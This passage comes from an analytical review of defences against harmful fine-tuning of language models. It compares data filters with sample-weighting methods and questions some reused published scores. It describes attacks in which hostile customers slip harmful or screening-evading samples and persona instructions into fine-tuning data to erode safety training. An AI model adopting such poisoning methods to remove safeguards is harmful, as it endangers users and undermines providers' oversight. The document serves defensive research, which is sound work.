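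Two ablations by Hu and colleagues separate the effect of the weights from that of the alignment data. When 30% of the film-review file was harmful, the full method had a harmful score of 1.2. Mixing in the alignment data without weights gave 11.2, and using the weights without the alignment data gave 78.1. With no defence, a harmful share of only 20% had produced a score of 61.7, so training on refusals seems to account for most of the protection and the weights for roughly the last ten points. On benign data, the refusals might therefore protect the model even if the weights could not identify any risky samples.

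Hu and colleagues also tested an identity-shifting attack, with the persona instruction added to every sample. The scheduler's harmful score stayed between 1.5 and 1.7 as the share of harmful samples rose from 10% to 80%, while Booster's rose from 16.2 to 77.4. But the files still contained harmful samples that the scheduler could down-weight. A harder test would fine-tune on Dolly with refusals mixed in, with and without learned weights, and use dangerous prompts from a different collection.

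### Constraining the update instead

Data that a hostile customer has built to pass screening can also remove a model's safety training. Some defences avoid having to recognise such samples by limiting what any sample can do to the model. In SPARD, which Chen and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, the provider sets a limit τ on the model's loss on a set of safe answers. After each training step on the customer's data, the algorithm checks this loss on a safe example. If the loss is above the limit, the algorithm moves the parameters against the gradient *g* of the safety loss, with a step size of $(L_{\text{safe}} - \tau) / \|g\|^2$ up to a fixed maximum. For example, with a loss of 0.5, a limit of 0.2 and a squared gradient length of 3, the step size is 0.1. The researchers added harmful samples equal to 10% of the task data and fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B on school mathematics. Across four sources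 of harmful data, GPT-4o mini rated an average of 9.5% of answers as harmful with SPARD, compared with 87.9% with no defence and 19.0% before fine-tuning. Accuracy on the task was 85.8%, one point lower than with no defence. The results still depend heavily on the choice of safe examples. In one test, the share of harmful answers was 68.8% with examples unlike the customer's data and 11.4% with more similar ones. The limit is also another threshold set by hand, at 0.2 in the experiments, though a provider can base it on the original model's loss on the same safe answers. The main tests all included harmful samples, so they don't show how well the limit would work on a file like Dolly.

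## What the direct comparisons show

The most direct published comparison of filters with weights is in an appendix to the preprint of Hu and colleagues' NeurIPS paper. It compares the Bayesian Data Scheduler with two filters, SAFT and the yes-or-no model judge, and its heading names the film-review dataset, SST2. Each cell below gives the harmful score, then fine-tuning accuracy.

| Method | 10% harmful | 30% harmful |
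|---|---|---|
| Model judge | 35.2 / 90.0 | 40.5 / 89.7 |
| SAFT | 27.6 / 91.3 | 29.6 / 90.9 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.2 / 93.7 | 1.2 / 93.3 |

On these figures, a model trained on data filtered with SAFT gives unsafe answers more than twenty times as often as one trained with the scheduler. Hu and colleagues attribute the filters' high harmful scores to false negatives and their lower accuracy to false positives.

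### Four familiar scores

All four harmful scores for the filters match, to the decimal, those that Choi and colleagues published when they introduced SAFT. But their experiment did not use film reviews, and it differed from the scheduler's in almost every other respect.

| | SAFT experiment | Scheduler's standard experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, chat version | Llama 2 7B |
| Benign samples | Question-and-answer pairs from BeaverTails | Film reviews |
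| Size of the user dataset | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Passes through the data | 4 | 20 |
| Learning rate | 0.00002 | 0.00001 |

The likely explanation for the match is that Hu and colleagues copied the harmful scores from the earlier paper instead of running the filters on film reviews, though this is an inference. Coincidence is very unlikely. The original scores are averages over three runs, with standard deviations between 0.5 and 1.5 points. If someone repeated the SAFT experiment exactly, with three new runs and the same spread, all four averages would match to the decimal about once in 100,000 attempts.

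The judge's scores would also make little sense for film reviews. With no defence, that task gave a harmful score of 33.7 when 10% of the file was harmful and 49.3 at 15%. A score of 35.2 for the 10% file would therefore mean that the file was still about 10% harmful after filtering, so the judge had achieved nothing. But a score of 40.5 for the 30% file would mean that filtering had reduced its harmful share to about 12%, which requires removing at least two thirds of the harmful samples. A judge looks at one sample at a time, so it should not catch most of the harmful samples in one file and almost none in the other. On BeaverTails, the score with no filter rose only from 35.2 to 40.9, so both of the judge's scores are explained if filtering did nothing useful at either share.

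The film-review accuracies cannot have come from Choi and colleagues, who measured how closely answers matched reference answers and reported no film-review accuracy. Hu and colleagues may have run the filters themselves to get the accuracies, but then they would also have had their own harmful scores to report.

### Why the gap does not measure the effect of weights

If the scores are reused, the gap of 26 to 28 points between SAFT and the scheduler combines the effect of weighting with differences in the model, the benign data, the length of training and the use of alignment data. The size of the gap then depends mostly on which experiment the filter's score comes from. On BeaverTails with 30% harmful data, even a perfect filter left a harmful score of 32.0. That would still be about 31 points worse than the scheduler's score, so false negatives cannot be the main cause of the gap.

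A perfect filter would leave only clean film reviews for fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured a harmful score of 1.3 for ordinary fine-tuning on clean reviews, practically the same as the scheduler's 1.2. The filtered model would still be less accurate, at about 81.5% compared with more than 93% for the scheduler, even though the filter removed no benign samples. A provider could probably avoid this gap by training on refusals and the task together after filtering, as the scheduler does.

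Scores taken from another paper can mislead even when the model, the task and the share of harmful data are nominally the same. *Antibody* and the scheduler paper both tested three older approaches on Llama 2 7B, using film reviews with 20% harmful data, but reported very different harmful scores for them.

| Method | Hu and colleagues | *Antibody* |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.7 | 36.3 |
| Lisa | 39.1 | 22.9 |
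| Booster | 25.5 | 14.3 |

The Monash group used separate data splits, almost 5,000 alignment samples and a different set of test prompts, any of which could contribute to the difference. There is also no fixed factor for converting one paper's scores into the other's, because the two scores with no defence are close on school mathematics with a 10% share, at 14.8 and 15.6. Comparing the published scores is therefore not a sound way to rank Antibody against the scheduler.

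### How much the alignment data contributes

The scheduler's ablations are better evidence about weights because they use the same task and harmful data throughout. On the film-review file with 30% harmful data, adding weights to plain mixing with alignment data lowered the harmful score from 11.2 to 1.2, or from 112 unsafe answers to 12 in a test with 1,000 prompts. That drop is too large to come from the choice of prompts. Accuracy fell only from 93.7% to 93.3%, or about three reviews in a test set of 872.

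This is the best available estimate of what the scheduler's weights add, though it covers only one task and one proportion of harmful data. The baseline weights every sample equally, so the comparison shows that reducing the influence of harmful samples helps. Filtering also reduces their influence, and these figures don't show whether it would have worked as well.

The ablation without alignment data is harder to interpret. The harmful score was 78.1 with 30% harmful data and 77.9 with 10%. With no defence, the score at 10% was only 33.7, so the weights appear to have more than doubled the harmful score. Hu and colleagues explain that without alignment data, the model does not learn what is safe, so harmful samples no longer have a consistently high loss and the weights are wrong.

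A simpler reason may be that the models differed in earlier safety training. The undefended model in these experiments had safety training before it saw the customer's data, whereas the scheduler's algorithm starts from what the paper calls a base model and teaches it refusals and the task at the same time. If that base model had no earlier safety training, removing the alignment data left it with none. This would also explain why the score hardly depended on the harmful share, since a model that never learned to refuse needs few harmful samples to become unsafe. We would then learn little from the result about how the weights would work on an already aligned model.

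*Antibody* gives better evidence on that point because its method does not mix refusals into fine-tuning. Weighting the training data for an already aligned model still cut the harmful score on mathematics by about two thirds.

Lisa uses alignment data without weighting the customer's samples, so it provides a check on the effect of alignment data without weighting. The table below shows harmful scores from the scheduler paper for files with 10% harmful data. It also includes DSIR, the selection method used as a baseline for SEAL.

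| Method | Film reviews | News | Mathematics | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 33.7 | 30.7 | 14.8 | 40.7 |
| DSIR | 56.1 | 48.4 | 46.2 | 58.6 |
| Lisa | 23.7 | 16.8 | 5.1 | 14.3 |
| Bayesian Data Scheduler | 1.2 | 1.1 | 2.0 | 2.3 |

Lisa removed about two thirds of the harm on mathematics and AlpacaEval but less than a third on film reviews. It also reduced accuracy on mathematics from 15.2% to 12.0%. Hu and colleagues argue that Lisa "fundamentally lacks a deweighting mechanism" and so needs more alignment data as the share of harmful data grows.

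Their own ablation suggests that this is not the main explanation. Plain mixing has no weights either, yet it scored 11.2 with 30% harmful data, while Lisa scored 39.1 with only 20%. Mixing trains on examples from both datasets in every step, whereas Lisa alternates between the datasets and penalizes how far the model drifts in each period. In these experiments, how the refusals were used in training made a larger difference than the weights did.

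The AlpacaEval results in *Antibody* also suggest that training on refusals matters. In those results, Lisa, which trains on refusals but does not weight samples, was safer than Antibody, which weights samples but does not train on refusals during fine-tuning. A provider with alignment data would give up a lot of safety if it used weights or a filter without also training on that data.

### Why DSIR made the models less safe

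DSIR is the only selection method in the scheduler paper whose harmful scores do not also appear in the SAFT paper, and it did much worse than no defence. The paper doesn't state the harmful share for this comparison, but 10% is its default, and the scheduler's scores on the first three tasks are the same as in the main experiments. (On AlpacaEval, its score is 1.2 in this comparison and 2.3 in the main one.)

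DSIR favours samples that are more typical of a reference dataset than of the file they come from. For a sample *z*, it estimates the ratio

$$r(z) = \frac{p_{\text{reference}}(z)}{p_{\text{user}}(z)}$$

and is more likely to select samples with a high ratio. It estimates both probabilities from the words and short phrases in the text. Suppose "poison" makes up one word in 1,000 in the reference data and one in 10,000 in the customer's file. Each use of the word then multiplies a sample's ratio by 10. If "film" makes up one word in 100,000 in the reference data and one in 100 in the file, each use divides the ratio by 1,000.

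This works against safety because the reference is the alignment dataset, which pairs dangerous questions with refusals. A dangerous question with a compliant answer shares much of that vocabulary, while a film review shares almost none of it. DSIR would therefore keep the harmful samples and drop the reviews. On the film-review task, it scored 56.1, which is what ordinary fine-tuning would give if roughly 18% of the data were harmful. Dropping 440 of the 900 reviews and keeping all 100 harmful samples would produce that share. Accuracy was also lower than with no defence on all four tasks, as one would expect if DSIR discarded task data.

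The same method did reasonably well in the SEAL experiments because the reference data there came from the same source as the customer's benign data, so examples that resembled it were more likely to be benign.

Hu and colleagues say that DSIR fails because the user dataset and the alignment dataset are too dissimilar. They also credit the scheduler with handling uncertainty about ambiguous samples. The comparison doesn't test the second claim, because the two methods score samples in nearly opposite ways. DSIR's ratios would still have favoured the harmful samples if used as continuous weights. A provider could reverse the rule and remove the samples that most resemble the alignment dataset. That might work well on film reviews, but it would fail for a customer such as Ayala, whose legitimate data was about violence.

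### Who has compared what

The scheduler paper criticises SEAL for its hard labels and hand-set threshold but reports no experiment with SEAL. The two methods learn their weights in almost the same way, so running SEAL with the same alignment dataset would have been close to a direct comparison between removing data and weighting it.

*Antibody* does not fill the gap, because its experiments don't include SEAL, any other filter, or the scheduler. Its objections to SEAL, such as the fixed percentage, are based on how the methods are designed. It also lists the scheduler among "data filtering" methods, although the scheduler removes nothing.

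| Work | Selection methods in the comparison | Methods that weight samples during training | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | SAFT, model judge, random removal | None | Llama 2 7B Chat, Vicuna 7B |
| Shen and colleagues | SEAL, DSIR, random selection | None | Llama 3 8B, Merlinite 7B, Pythia 2.8B |
| Hu and colleagues | DSIR; SAFT and the model judge, probably with reused scores | Bayesian Data Scheduler | Llama 2 7B |
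| *Antibody* | None | Antibody | Llama 2 7B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B |

The TOSS and DataShield papers compare SEAL, but with other ways of selecting tokens or samples. *Shape it Up!* is closer to the comparison needed here, because it covers both hard filters and the continuous weights of Star-DSS. But if Star-DSS did better than a filter, the reason could be its finer-grained scores or its pull towards the aligned model.

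Other work has combined a filter with safety training. One example is the test that added safety examples to SEAL's selection. Another is Ref-Teacher, a 2025 method mentioned in *Antibody*, in which a safety-aligned teacher model filters out harmful data and passes on its safety knowledge to the model being fine-tuned. A defense that filters data can therefore still use alignment data, which accounts for much of the scheduler's success.

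### The missing experiment

A fair test would use the same model, user dataset and alignment dataset throughout, score every sample the same way, and use those scores once to remove samples and once to weight them. The scheduler paper reports only part of such a test, for film reviews with 30% harmful data.

| | All samples count equally | Cut | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| With alignment data during fine-tuning | 11.2 | Not reported | 1.2 |
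| Without alignment data during fine-tuning | Not reported | Not reported for film reviews | 78.1 |

The empty cell in the first row matters most. A very rough estimate for it assumes that the harmful score rises in a straight line, from about 1 on a clean file to 11.2 with 30% harmful data. At the error rates Huang and colleagues report for the BeaverTails moderation model, a filter would leave 23 of the 300 harmful samples and about 675 of the 700 reviews. The remaining file would be 3.3% harmful, giving a score of about 2. At SAFT's error rates on BeaverTails, it would be 18% harmful, giving a score of about 7. Both estimates could be too low, because with no defence the score rises fastest when the share of harmful data is small. Still, a good filter with alignment data might come within a few points of the scheduler, whereas the published comparison suggests a gap of more than 25.

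The experiment would be fairly simple with Hu and colleagues' neural version of the scheduler, because it gives each new sample a fixed weight. Researchers could repeat its test on unseen film reviews, using the same weights to decide which samples to remove.

To test weights that change during training, they could run the standard scheduler and replace its weights $\sigma_i(\omega)$ in the model's update with

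$$c_i = \begin{cases} 1/K & \text{if } \sigma_i(\omega) \ge 1/N, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where *N* is the number of samples in the file and *K* is the number whose weight is at least average. This rule needs no estimate of the harmful share. The values of $c_i$ add up to one, just as the scheduler's weights do, so the user dataset as a whole would count as much against the alignment dataset in both runs. Without this control, a cut could look safer simply because it left less customer data to compete with the refusals. The algorithm would keep updating ω for the samples it had dropped, which would let them return, and it would have to wait a few passes before cutting, since the first small changes in the weights mean little.

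In Hu and colleagues' plots, the scheduler's weights fall into two groups, with most of the benign samples in the higher group and almost all of the harmful ones in the lower. On film reviews, a threshold between the groups would therefore keep nearly the same samples that the scheduler weights most heavily, and the two runs might well perform equally. A harder test would mix harmful samples with ordinary instructions or with benign pairs from BeaverTails, where more samples are ambiguous and continuous weights should help most.

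A fair comparison also has to keep the alignment dataset the same size. When the Monash group reduced theirs from 4,972 samples to 1,000, Antibody's average harmful score over three tasks rose from 1.3 to 6.4, a larger change than the likely difference between removing data well and weighting it well. 1,000 test prompts would also be too few for results this close. If one model gave 12 unsafe answers and the other 22, chance alone could produce a gap at least that large about one time in twelve, so researchers would need more prompts and several training runs for each method.
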